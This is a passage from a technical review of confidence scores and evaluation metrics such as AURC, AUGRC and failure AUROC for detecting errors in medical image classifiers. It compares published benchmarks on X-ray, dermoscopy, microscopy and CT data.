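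Excess AURC (E-AURC) subtracts the AURC of a perfect order, so the best possible value is always 0. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026), a study of systems that outline organs on scans, uses it to compare results across hospitals. E-AURC still depends partly on the classifier's accuracy. A random order has an E-AURC of about 0.095 when the classifier is 90% accurate and 0.179 when it is 80% accurate, although both orders are equally uninformative. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* proposes a normalised version that is always 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one.

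### Should accuracy count?

Bernhardt and colleagues avoid risk-coverage curves because the classifier's accuracy affects them. An ensemble's curve, for example, will usually be lower than a single network's even if the ensemble is no better at ranking its predictions.

Jaeger and colleagues object that failure AUROC leaves out accuracy, which is unfair to confidence scores whose training prevents errors. For example, they compare ConfidNet with Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100. ConfidNet had the higher failure AUROC, which confirmed what its inventors had reported. But the classifier used with dropout was right on 75.5% of the images, compared with 73.3% for ConfidNet's. Dropout had the better AURC (0.067 against 0.073, where lower is better) because that metric also accounts for accuracy.

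Reporting accuracy next to failure AUROC would make such effects visible, but researchers still could not tell which method is better when one has higher accuracy and the other has higher failure AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because it combines the two without requiring researchers to choose weights.

I think the two groups are answering different questions. A developer who wants to add a safeguard to an existing classifier cannot change its accuracy and needs to know which confidence score ranks its predictions best. A hospital choosing between complete systems should care about how many wrong predictions go undetected, regardless of whether the system prevents errors or catches them.

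### One confident error can dominate AURC

Two years later, members of the same research group, including Jaeger, found a serious flaw in AURC, the metric they had recommended. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives too much weight to a few errors with very high confidence. The table illustrates this with three invented scores, each ranking 20 predictions from most confident (rank 1) to least confident (rank 20). It also includes AUGRC, the metric the paper proposes instead.

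| Score | Ranks of the wrong predictions | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 19, 20 | 85% | 0.67 | 0.188 | 0.054 |
| B | 12, 13, 15 | 85% | 0.67 | 0.071 | 0.054 |
| C | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 80% | 0.63 | 0.108 | 0.080 |

A and B have the same accuracy and failure AUROC, but A's AURC is more than twice as high. C has lower accuracy and failure AUROC than A but still has a better AURC. A's error at rank 1 contributes 0.180 of its AURC of 0.188, because it makes the selective risk 100% when the system accepts one prediction, 50% when it accepts two and 33% when it accepts three.

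In general, an error at rank *t* adds

(1/*N*) × (1/*t* + 1/(*t* + 1) + … + 1/*N*)

to AURC, which is close to (1/*N*) ln(*N*/*t*). *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the same logarithmic weight in a more general form. Among 1,000 predictions, an error at rank 1 counts about 11 times as much as one at rank 500.

Traub and colleagues trace the flaw to the selective risk itself. Selective risk is the chance that a prediction is wrong given that the system has accepted it, which is useful to a patient whose prediction the system has already accepted. A benchmark, they argue, should consider everyone whose image enters the system, including those whose images it will refer. They therefore divide by all predictions and call the result the generalised risk:

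generalised risk = accepted wrong predictions / all predictions

In the example with 1,000 images, 50 accepted errors give a generalised risk of 5%, compared with a selective risk of 6.5%. The difference is much larger at low coverage. If the system accepts only ten predictions and one is wrong, the selective risk is 10% but the generalised risk is 0.1%.

AUGRC is the generalised risk averaged over all levels of coverage. Among *N* predictions, an error at rank *t* adds (*N* − *t* + ½)/*N*², so its weight falls linearly with rank. Among 1,000 predictions, an error at rank 1 counts about twice as much as one at rank 500.

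AUGRC depends only on accuracy (*acc*) and failure AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · *acc* · (1 − *acc*) + ½ (1 − *acc*)²

AUGRC is the chance that, for two images drawn at random, the classifier is wrong about the first and more confident about it than about the second. The formula's first term covers the case in which the second prediction is right, and the second term covers the case in which both are wrong. Traub and colleagues instead describe AUGRC as the chance that either both predictions are wrong or a wrong one is ranked above a right one, but that chance is twice the AUGRC.

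Suppose a single network has an accuracy of 0.90 and a failure AUROC of 0.80, while an ensemble has an accuracy of 0.92 and a failure AUROC of 0.78:

Single network: 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.10 + ½ × 0.10² = 0.0230

Ensemble: 0.22 × 0.92 × 0.08 + ½ × 0.08² = 0.0194

Averaged over all levels of coverage, the single network leaves 23 silent failures per 1,000 images and the ensemble about 19. The ensemble ranks its predictions less well by confidence, but its lower error rate more than makes up for this. The two would leave equally many silent failures if the ensemble's failure AUROC fell to 0.73. Near the single network's values, raising accuracy by one percentage point reduces silent failures as much as raising failure AUROC by almost three points.

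Bernhardt and colleagues would prefer the single network's score, while Traub and colleagues would prefer the ensemble. Both would rank scores that leave the predictions unchanged, such as the softmax baseline, DOCTOR, TrustScore and ConfidNet applied to the same network, in the same order, because AUGRC falls steadily as failure AUROC rises when accuracy is fixed. AURC may rank these scores differently, as A and B show.

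### How much the choice of metric matters

Traub and colleagues recalculated the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues with both AURC and AUGRC. On images from the same source as the training data, the top three of the 13 confidence scores changed on five of the six datasets when AUGRC replaced AURC. Traub and colleagues also ranked the scores on 500 random resamples of each test set and found the rankings stable under both metrics, so chance variation in the test images is unlikely to explain the changes.

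The evidence for medical images is weaker than this result suggests. Only one of the six datasets is medical, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue. On its original test images, each of the 13 scores had the same rank under both metrics when equal values shared a rank. With ties treated this way, the top three changed on only three datasets: one of small photographs, one of house numbers, and one of larger photographs.

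The clearest example of AURC ranking methods incorrectly comes from CIFAR-10. The reserve score from Deep Gamblers had a more accurate classifier and a better ranking than dropout with entropy, yet dropout had the better (lower) AURC. A handful of very confident errors, out of 446, considerably raised the AURC of Deep Gamblers. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may also amplify the effect of bad labels.

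AURC can still be a reasonable choice when a system will accept only its most confident predictions. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) keeps excess AURC as its main metric because AUGRC gives less weight to errors at low coverage, where its detectors are meant to operate. The two metrics agreed closely in that study, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A hospital might likewise want software to clear only the safest tenth of its X-rays, in which case score A's error at rank 1 would be worse than any of score B's errors. But the error rate at 10% coverage would tell that hospital more than any average over all coverages. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC, limited to the range of coverage that matters for the application.

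AURC is still common in medical research. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) and *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) both report it, using the softmax baseline as the confidence score.

### Calibration does not measure ranking

A well-calibrated score can be read as a probability, which makes it tempting to assume that better calibration also means better failure detection. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

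ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) · |accuracyₘ − average confidenceₘ|

where *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in group *m*.

Bernhardt and colleagues show with a simulation that a large calibration error need not affect ranking. They drew 10,000 predictions, each with a chance *x* of being right, spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model uses *x* as its confidence. The other makes the same predictions but has a confidence of 0.9 + 0.1*x*, which never falls below 90% even though the model is wrong half the time. The calibration errors are 0.02 and 0.45, but both models have a failure AUROC of 0.82 because their confidence scores put the predictions in the same order.

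The simulation also shows that a failure AUROC of 1 can be an unrealistic target. The first model's confidence is the exact chance that each prediction is right, so no other score could be expected to rank the predictions better. Its AUROC is still only 0.82, because chance determines which predictions turn out wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, therefore treat this unavoidable uncertainty as a separate part of the gap between a real system and a perfect ranking.

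A classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.90 has a calibration error of 0, but its confidence scores cannot be used to distinguish any of its errors from its correct predictions.

Some calibration methods make confidence scores worse at ranking correct predictions above errors. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the average accuracy of its group, which may leave only ten different values. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), this lowered the failure AUROC because predictions in the same group became tied. Other common metrics, such as the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, mix calibration with ranking, so they can improve without the system getting better at finding its errors.

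### What temperature scaling does to the order

As the skin-lesion example showed, temperature scaling can reorder predictions when there are more than two classes. The reason lies in the formula for the probability of the predicted class at a temperature *T*:

*s*(*T*) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−*d*ⱼ/*T*))

where *d*ⱼ is the gap between the largest logit and the logit of another class *j*. With two classes there is only one gap, and the image with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more classes, confidence depends on several gaps, and a change of temperature does not affect them all equally.

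| Logits | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −10) | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Raising the temperature can change how images rank by confidence. For example, one image may have one close rival class and one practically impossible class, while a second image starts with higher confidence and has two moderately distant rivals. A higher temperature gives both of the second image's rivals more probability, but the first image's impossible class stays near zero. The second image therefore loses more confidence and drops below the first. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images rank in a different order at each of three temperatures.

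This matters for medical benchmarks because many have more than two classes, including four of the six datasets that Bernhardt and colleagues used. The size of the effect in practice is less clear. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration on CIFAR-100 but left excess AURC almost unchanged, and they argue that swaps are very rare. Earlier studies that they cite found small improvements in ranking. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a temperature of about 15 reduced the softmax baseline's failure AUROC from 0.841 to 0.789. This scaling is far stronger than in the table, so the result shows that the effect can be large but not that it usually is. The ultrasound audit sensibly reports AURC both before and after scaling.

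### Ties, pooling and small test sets

Two papers can report different values of the same metric for the same predictions, and one reason is that programs handle tied confidences differently. Suppose 200 of 1,000 predictions have a confidence of exactly 1 and one of them is wrong. The error adds 0.0075 to AURC if the software lists it first, but only 0.0016 if it is listed last of the 200. Jaeger and colleagues found that one widely used program ordered ties arbitrarily, while another let the risk drop to zero at the end of the curve, which favoured methods with many ties at the highest confidence. *ShiftGuard* avoids the problem by averaging over all possible orders of tied predictions.

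AUGRC has a similar but smaller problem. Its value depends slightly on whether the software joins the points of the curve with straight lines or steps, and *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) warns that this can change which of two methods ranks higher.

Pooling predictions can also distort the AURC. The Pap smear study divides its data into five parts and fits a separate temperature for each, so a confidence of 0.9 may mean something different in each part. The AURC for the combined predictions can therefore differ noticeably from the average of the five separate values.

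On X-rays with several findings, pooling the findings can make a score look better than it is. If a classifier is often wrong about one finding and rarely about another, a score can achieve a good failure AUROC just by rating the second finding higher, without separating right from wrong predictions within either. Chapagai and colleagues saw signs of this with a score based on the location of the network's attention. In Hanoi, its failure AUROC was 0.62 for all reported findings pooled, but the median for individual findings was only 0.53.

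Small test sets add random error to every metric. The breast ultrasound data that Bernhardt and colleagues used has about 40 wrong predictions, so a measured FPR of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points. The choice of threshold adds more uncertainty. A benchmark can find the threshold that gives 80% TPR on the test images themselves, but a hospital has to set its threshold in advance. Rabanser and Papernot note that when the threshold is set in advance, coverage typically misses its target by about √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*), where *c* is the target and *m* is the number of validation images. With a target of 80% and the breast ultrasound dataset's 78 validation images, coverage would typically miss by about 4.5 percentage points, even if new patients resemble those in the validation set.

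## Results on images like the training data

The first medical studies of failure detection relied on Monte Carlo dropout. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, used it with networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes. They reported that dropout captured uncertainty better than straightforward alternatives and that referring uncertain cases improved the diagnoses. Kurz, Hauser and colleagues (2022), in their review *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, add that accuracy in this study rose notably when the researchers set aside at least the most uncertain 20% of images. In another study they reviewed, the dropout outputs varied more for false alarms than for correctly detected disease.

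If accuracy rises as low-confidence images are set aside, this shows only that the confidence score is better than chance. Setting aside the images with the lowest softmax probability would normally raise accuracy too, so researchers have to compare dropout with this baseline under the same conditions to show that its extra passes are worthwhile.

### Nine scores on six datasets

Bernhardt and colleagues made this comparison in 2022 for nine scores: the softmax baseline, DOCTOR, Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation, SWAG, deep ensembles, DUQ, TrustScore and ConfidNet. One of their six datasets, EyePACS, consists of retina photographs. They split its disease grades into two classes, as Leibig and colleagues had done.

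The last two columns of the table show how well the classifiers themselves performed. For the two yes-or-no tasks, the figure is the AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a random image with the disease a higher disease probability than a random image without it. This AUC measures diagnosis and is different from the failure AUROC.

| Dataset | Task | Number of images | Pixels | Single network | Ensemble of three |
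|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 9 classes of colon tissue under the microscope | Over 5,000 for testing | 28 × 28 | 83.8% right | 85.3% right |
| TissueMNIST | 8 types of kidney cell under the microscope | Over 5,000 for testing | 28 × 28 | 66.3% right | 68.2% right |
| OrganAMNIST | 11 organs in CT slices | Over 5,000 for testing | 28 × 28 | 90.2% right | 92.1% right |
| BUSI | Normal, benign or malignant breast ultrasound | 780 in total | 224 × 224 | 74.0% right | 74.2% right |
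| RSNA Pneumonia | Signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays | 26,684 in total | 224 × 224 | AUC 0.871 | AUC 0.877 |
| EyePACS | Sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy | 88,702 in total, 42,670 for testing | 512 × 512 | AUC 0.899 | AUC 0.918 |

Bernhardt and colleagues included images of 28 × 28 pixels, which are too small for clinical use, because they allow fast experiments with large test sets and because even simple networks classify them reasonably well.

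The classifiers were ResNets, a standard family of image networks. They had 50 layers for pneumonia and retinopathy and 18 for the other tasks. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the training five times from different random starting points. They trained all the networks with dropout but switched it off at test time for every score except Monte Carlo dropout.

None of the other eight scores consistently beat the softmax baseline across the six datasets, either on failure AUROC or on the share of errors the system lets through when it accepts 80% of correct predictions. Results varied between datasets, so a different score might still work better on a hospital's own images, but the benchmark gives no reason to expect this of any particular score.

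Bernhardt and colleagues then repeated the test with two other network designs, DenseNet-121 and WideResNet-50, and again found no score that reliably beat the baseline. They left out SWAG, ConfidNet and DUQ because each needs separate training, so the evidence on these three scores comes only from ResNets.

### How many errors the scores still miss

The failure AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, so the confidence scores separated errors from correct predictions much better than chance, but many errors still went undetected on most datasets. An AUROC in this range can leave a large share of errors undetected. If the scores of correct and wrong predictions follow two bell curves of equal width, a system with a failure AUROC of 0.75 that accepts 80% of the correct predictions would also accept about 45% of the wrong ones. With a failure AUROC of 0.85, it would still accept about 27%. Real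 scores don't follow bell curves exactly, so these percentages are approximate.

On the pneumonia and retinopathy tasks, where the cut-off allows false alarms on 20% of healthy images, failure AUROC probably depends mostly on how well a score identifies those false alarms. If 20 of 100 patients have the disease and the classifier detects 16, it misses four and raises 16 false alarms among the 80 healthy patients. Four fifths of the failures are then false alarms, so a score could have a good failure AUROC even if it ranks the missed patients badly. Reporting separate figures for false alarms and missed disease would show whether this happens.

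### Ensembles, TrustScore and DUQ

Ensembles lowered the error rate on all six datasets. On OrganAMNIST, it fell from 9.8% to 7.9%, a reduction of about a fifth. On TissueMNIST, it fell from 33.7% to 31.8%, a reduction of only about 6%, and on BUSI it barely changed. But the ensembles were not consistently better at giving their errors lower confidence than their correct predictions.

SWAG also improved some classifiers. On BUSI it classified 79.2% of the images correctly, compared with 74.0% for the single network. But the BUSI test set has only 156 images, so the difference is about eight images.

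TrustScore performed well on four datasets but much worse than the other scores on TissueMNIST and RSNA Pneumonia. Bernhardt and colleagues mapped the networks' internal features in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar images close together, and found that the classes were less clearly separated on these two datasets than on the others. This could plausibly explain the poor results, because an image in an overlapping region has close neighbours from more than one class, so TrustScore's ratio of distances stays near 1 whether the prediction is right or wrong. However, t-SNE maps can distort distances, and six datasets are too few to rule out other causes.

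DUQ's weak classifier on BUSI reached the same accuracy in all five training runs, which is rare for separately trained networks. The most likely reason is that training failed and the network assigned every image to the same class, in which case no confidence score could have made up for the failure.

Averaging ten dropout passes instead of using a single pass changed the classifiers' average accuracy or AUC by at most 0.006 on every dataset. The benchmark's dropout result shows only that averaging the passes does not reliably help. The dropout scores ignore disagreement between the passes, so the benchmark does not test whether that disagreement is useful.

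### Adding disagreement to confidence

Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, tested disagreement directly. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, on 137,593 chest X-rays from one hospital. They trained it to detect eight findings: an enlarged heart, lung congestion, and fluid, opacities or collapsed tissue on the left or right.

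They used the usual definition of a failure, a prediction on the wrong side of 0.5 according to the radiologist's label. Their baseline measure of confidence was the distance of each finding's probability from 0.5. For a yes-or-no finding with a cut-off of 0.5, this ranks predictions exactly as the softmax baseline does. They also ran each image 30 times with dropout on and measured the standard deviation of the probabilities. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then estimated the chance of error by weighting the confidence and the standard deviation.

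Confidence alone had a failure AUROC of 0.74, and the combination reached 0.77. The gain was 0.023 (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.033).

This result is compatible with the findings of Bernhardt and colleagues, because a signal added to the softmax probability only has to separate some predictions that have similar probabilities, while a signal that replaces it has to carry all of its information and more. The invented example below has four groups of 100 predictions each.

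| Probability of the predicted class | Dropout passes | Wrong predictions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Steady | 2 |
| 0.95 | Varying | 8 |
| 0.60 | Steady | 35 |
| 0.60 | Varying | 45 |

In this example, ranking these predictions by probability gives a failure AUROC of 0.75. Ranking them by spread alone gives only 0.56, because the steady groups include 35 of the errors made at a probability of 0.60. Ranking by probability and using spread to break ties raises the failure AUROC to 0.78.

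The example also shows that spread can be useful even when the probabilities are well calibrated. Predictions with a probability of 0.95 are wrong 5% of the time on average and those with 0.60 are wrong 40% of the time, so the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Spread still helps because it divides each group into a safer half and a riskier half.

Unlike the plain baseline, a combined score needs labelled examples of right and wrong predictions to set its weights, which makes it a small learned scorer. Because it has only two inputs, it needs far fewer errors to learn from than a network such as ConfidNet. If spread turned out to be useless, the regression could give it a weight near zero and rank predictions as the baseline does.

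The evidence is weaker than the dataset's size suggests. The test set has 42,928 X-rays, but the confidence interval is much wider than that many images would normally give. Its width is consistent with a random sample of 500 X-rays that Hauke and colleagues used elsewhere in the study, so the gain was probably measured on about 4,000 predictions. The X-rays all come from one hospital. The labels also count a radiologist's "borderline" grade as a positive finding, so some of the failures may be disagreements about doubtful cases.

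Hauke and colleagues compare the combination only with a single pass, not with the average of the same 30 passes, which might have improved the ranking without any measure of spread. They also appear to pool all eight findings rather than compare results within each one, so part of the gain could come from telling difficult findings from easy ones.

Hauke and colleagues then gave the predictions to an AI agent based on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. For each finding, the agent either accepted the prediction or ordered another check, such as a second reading by a radiologist. The agent caught 63% of the classifier's errors when it received the raw probability and spread, and 79% when it received a simple flag computed from those two numbers.

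Among the half of the predictions with the larger spread, the flag reduced the share that the agent wrongly accepted from 8.5% to 2.7%. Much of this improvement came from the agent accepting fewer predictions overall, 16% with the flag compared with 34% without it. If both sets of figures are shares of all predictions in that half, the error rate among accepted predictions fell from 25% to 17%, a proportionally smaller improvement than the drop from 8.5% to 2.7%.

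### Different best scores for eyes and skin

*CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) adds a small trained module to a finished classifier to produce two scores. The first is a learned variance, which estimates how far the predicted probabilities will be from the true label. For the second, the module is trained to change the network's internal features as much as possible while keeping the final prediction the same. The score is how much the prediction still changes, and a large change indicates doubt.

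Xu and Fan tested the scores on two datasets. One contains retinal photographs, half from patients with suspected glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. The other, HAM10000, contains skin-lesion photographs in seven classes. The table gives the failure AUROC for both CUPID scores and three of the competing methods. Rate-in is a form of dropout that adjusts the dropout rate for each image, and a Bayesian neural network learns a distribution for its weights during training.

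| Score | Glaucoma | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| CUPID, learned variance | 0.870 | 0.769 |
| CUPID, change in prediction | 0.769 | 0.855 |
| Rate-in | 0.815 | 0.846 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.768 | 0.829 |

The best score on one dataset is among the weaker ones on the other, which agrees with the variation Bernhardt and colleagues saw. Xu and Fan attribute the reversal to different sources of uncertainty. The glaucoma photographs are noisier, so a score that captures noise should do well on them. The skin dataset has more classes, ranging from 142 to 6,705 images each, so a score that captures gaps in the network's knowledge should do better there. This may be right, but the datasets also differ in the organ, the disease and the number of classes, and comparing them cannot separate these causes.

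A larger problem is that the comparison does not include the softmax baseline. The training of the learned variance suggests why this matters. For one image, the loss is

Loss = ½ · *e*²/*v* + ½ · log *v*

where *e*² is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, and *v* is the variance. The loss is smallest when *v* equals the expected value of *e*². If the probabilities are accurate, that value is 1 − Σ *p*ₖ², which ranks images exactly as DOCTOR does. With two classes, as in the glaucoma task, this is also the softmax baseline's ranking. Like ConfidNet, the learned variance could therefore beat the baseline there only by discovering where the probabilities are wrong. Its failure AUROC of 0.870 might reflect such a discovery, or the baseline might have reached 0.870 as well.

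The competing dropout score also had a weak set-up. Xu and Fan trained a separate classifier for it, with one dropout layer at the end that switches off only 3% of the units. This classifier was right on 76.5% of the skin lesion images, compared with 82.1% for the one that CUPID used. The two scores were therefore tested on different errors, which makes their failure AUROCs hard to compare.

CUPID's results depend on where the module sits in the network. On the skin lesion images, moving it from the last stage to an earlier one raised the failure AUROC of the change-in-prediction score from 0.855 to 0.901 but worsened the AURC from 0.047 to 0.058. The module's position affected failure AUROC more than the choice between CUPID and Rate-in did.

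Chance may also have affected the glaucoma results, because the classifier got only about 70 of the 770 test images wrong. Xu and Fan report a margin of only 0.002 around the learned variance's score of 0.870, but that margin reflects only the variation from retraining the module on the same classifier. A different set of test images could easily move the score by 0.03. The gap between CUPID's two scores is probably real, but its lead of 0.041 over the Bayesian network is much less certain.

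### When failure does not mean a wrong label

In *SpatialUQ*, Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues (2026) report that dropout and confidence performed worst. They cite Baur, Samek and Ma's 2025 benchmark of 13 methods on chest X-rays as evidence that no single method is always best. They propose a new method that needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It runs the classifier on the whole X-ray and on five enlarged crops, one of each quarter and one of the centre, then measures how much the average prediction for the crops differs from the prediction for the whole image. A large difference indicates uncertainty.

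On 25,596 test images from NIH ChestX-ray14, with a DenseNet-121, the crop score had a failure AUROC of 0.784. Monte Carlo dropout had 0.664 and inverted confidence 0.401, which is worse than guessing. These figures seem to contradict the finding that the softmax baseline is hard to beat, but they measure something else. Mahbub and colleagues do not count a failure when the classifier gives a wrong label. They compute a Brier score for each X-ray,

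*B* = (1/14) Σ (*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ)²

where *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of finding *k* and *y*ₖ is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if not. The quarter of the X-rays with the highest Brier scores count as failures, so the failure rate is 25% no matter how good the classifier is.

This definition is especially awkward because of how the classifier was trained. To compensate for rare findings, Mahbub and colleagues gave positive examples up to 641 times as much weight as negative ones, which pushes probabilities up. Only 86 of the test images show a hernia, yet the average squared error for hernia is 0.94, so the network must give almost every X-ray a hernia probability of around 0.97. It can still rank patients with a hernia above most others. A developer could correct for the inflated probabilities by choosing a higher cut-off, but the Brier score penalises the inflation in full.

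Suppose an X-ray shows none of the 14 findings and the network gives each of them a probability of 0.70. The Brier score is 0.49, below the threshold of about 0.56, so the prediction counts as a success. If each probability is 0.80 instead, the score is 0.64 and the prediction counts as a failure. With a probability cut-off of 0.5, the network would be wrong about all 14 findings in both cases.

The example also explains why entropy did so badly. As the probabilities rise from 0.70 to 0.80, the entropy of each finding falls from 0.88 to 0.72 bits, so the "failure" looks more certain than the "success". On the DenseNet, entropy had a failure AUROC of 0.177. The score is still informative, because reversing its order gives an AUROC of 1 − 0.177 = 0.823. The table compares reversed entropy with the results for all three networks that Mahbub and colleagues trained. The combined score is a logistic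 regression on the crop score, entropy, confidence and a second measure of the difference between the whole image and its crops.

| Network | Monte Carlo dropout | Crop score | Combined score | Entropy | Entropy, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.664 | 0.784 | 0.832 | 0.177 | 0.823 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.536 | 0.784 | 0.871 | 0.121 | 0.879 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.650 | 0.750 | 0.831 | 0.170 | 0.830 |

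Reversed entropy needs a single pass and no crops. It beats the crop score on all three networks and comes close to the combined score or slightly exceeds it. A developer would need some labelled images to discover that the order is reversed, but the combined score needs them too. Its regression can learn the reversal from them, and most of its performance seems to come from this. On the DenseNet, leaving out entropy lowered the combined score's AUROC from 0.832 to 0.788, while leaving out the crop score lowered it only to 0.827.

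The confidence baseline has a different flaw, which is that Mahbub and colleagues use the highest of the 14 probabilities as the confidence for the whole X-ray. If the network correctly gave every finding a probability of 0.02, the prediction would count as extremely doubtful, although it would count as very safe under the measure Hauke and colleagues use, the distance from 0.5. The result also changed with the random start of training. Inverted confidence had an AUROC of 0.401 in the main run but between 0.57 and 0.59 in four others.

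Dropout performed close to chance only on the EfficientNet, where it was bad at finding X-rays with inflated probabilities. Even that result doesn't show that dropout is bad at finding wrong diagnoses.

For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs with one label per image, Mahbub and colleagues used the ordinary definition of failure. Across three networks, confidence had a failure AUROC of 0.913 to 0.923, compared with 0.641 to 0.717 for the crop score. Combining the scores gave 0.917 to 0.937, a gain of 0.004 to 0.023 over confidence alone. The largest gain was about the same size as the one Hauke and colleagues obtained by adding dropout's spread on chest X-rays.

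## Results when hospitals, scanners or disease types change

A hospital that adopts a classifier usually has different scanners and patients from the hospitals that supplied the training images. Bungert and colleagues built their 2023 benchmark around these differences, which Bernhardt and colleagues had mostly left out. The benchmark compared nine confidence scores on four medical tasks.

### Four tasks with built-in changes

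Bungert and colleagues simulated corruption by changing the brightness of the test images or adding motion blur, noise or elastic distortion, each at several strengths. To test a change of hospital or disease variant, they left the images from one hospital or one variant out of training and tested the classifier on those images.

| Task | Kept out to simulate a new site | Kept out to simulate an unseen disease variant |
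|---|---|---|
| Findings on chest X-rays, from three public collections | One whole collection, either NIH ChestX-ray14 or CheXpert | None |
| Benign or malignant skin lesions in magnified photographs (dermoscopy) | Images from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York or from Hospital Clínic in Barcelona | Keratosis-like lesions (benign) and actinic keratosis (counted as malignant) |
| Cells under a fluorescence microscope | 10 of 51 batches of images | None |
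| Benign or malignant lung nodules on CT | None | Nodules with spiky edges, or nodules with a low texture rating |

Some of these tasks are less precise than they appear. Four raters scored each lung nodule from 1 to 5 for malignancy, and the benchmark counts any average above 2 as malignant, so many doubtful nodules fall into that class. Each nodule also appears in five neighbouring slices, so there are fewer independent cases than images. New chest X-ray datasets can differ in labelling practices as well as scanners, and some of the additional "errors" may be disagreements between labels.

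The nine scores are the softmax baseline, softmax entropy, three scores from Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet, DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch, the reserve from Deep Gamblers, and the softmax probability of a Deep Gamblers network averaged over dropout passes. None uses a deep ensemble. For each task, Bungert and colleagues used the network design from the leading published result and averaged the results over three training runs.

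The table gives the AURC in percent for four of the scores. Lower values are better.

| Test images | Softmax baseline | Softmax averaged over dropout passes | ConfidNet | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, in-domain | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 14.7 |
| Chest X-ray, corrupted | 18.6 | 17.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Chest X-ray, new site | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Dermoscopy, in-domain | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
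| Dermoscopy, corrupted | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Dermoscopy, new site | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Dermoscopy, unseen lesion types | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 45.5 |
| Microscopy, in-domain | 13.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |
| Microscopy, corrupted | 55.6 | 56.5 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| Microscopy, new batches | 32.4 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 51.4 |
| Lung CT, in-domain | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Lung CT, corrupted | 8.2 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
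| Lung CT, unseen nodule types | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 20.2 |

Results mostly differ much more between rows than between confidence scores. The dermoscopy classifier does very well on familiar lesions but fails on unseen types, where the AURC is about 49%. Guessing between two classes with random confidence scores would give 50%. If the dermoscopy classifier was wrong about half the time, its confidence was almost uninformative. If it was wrong less often, its errors must have been among its most confident predictions. In either case, referring the least confident cases would hardly have helped.

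### Why dropout comes out best although no method beats softmax

Bungert and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the softmax baseline, but also that softmax averaged over dropout passes is the best score overall. Both conclusions can hold because Bungert and colleagues treat the dropout average as an improved softmax score. Jaeger and colleagues, whose framework they extended, also count both versions as softmax baselines. The negative conclusion applies to purpose-built scores such as ConfidNet, the confidence branch and the reserve, which did not reliably outperform softmax even in the conditions they were designed for.

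The dropout average has a lower AURC than a single softmax pass in eight of the 13 rows, the same AURC in four and a higher AURC in one. The eight improvements range from 0.4 to about 1 percentage point. All four ties are in dermoscopy, where the other two dropout scores also match the baseline to three digits. This would happen if every dropout pass gave the same output, perhaps because dropout was not active in that network. The dermoscopy results therefore probably don't measure the effect of dropout.

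Bungert and colleagues interpret the gains as better confidence scoring, but averaging several passes can also correct some predictions, which lowers the AURC even if the ranking does not improve. Their result is therefore consistent with that of Bernhardt and colleagues, who measured ranking alone and found no reliable benefit from dropout.

The softmax probability of the Deep Gamblers network, averaged over dropout passes, had the best (lowest) in-domain AURC on three of the four tasks. On lung CT, its AURC was 4.0%, compared with 6.7% for the baseline. But it did worse than the baseline on corrupted lung images (9.0% against 8.2%) and on chest X-rays from a new site (24.4% against 23.1%), so in-domain results were a poor guide to choosing a score for a new hospital.

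### One clinic's best score is another clinic's worst choice

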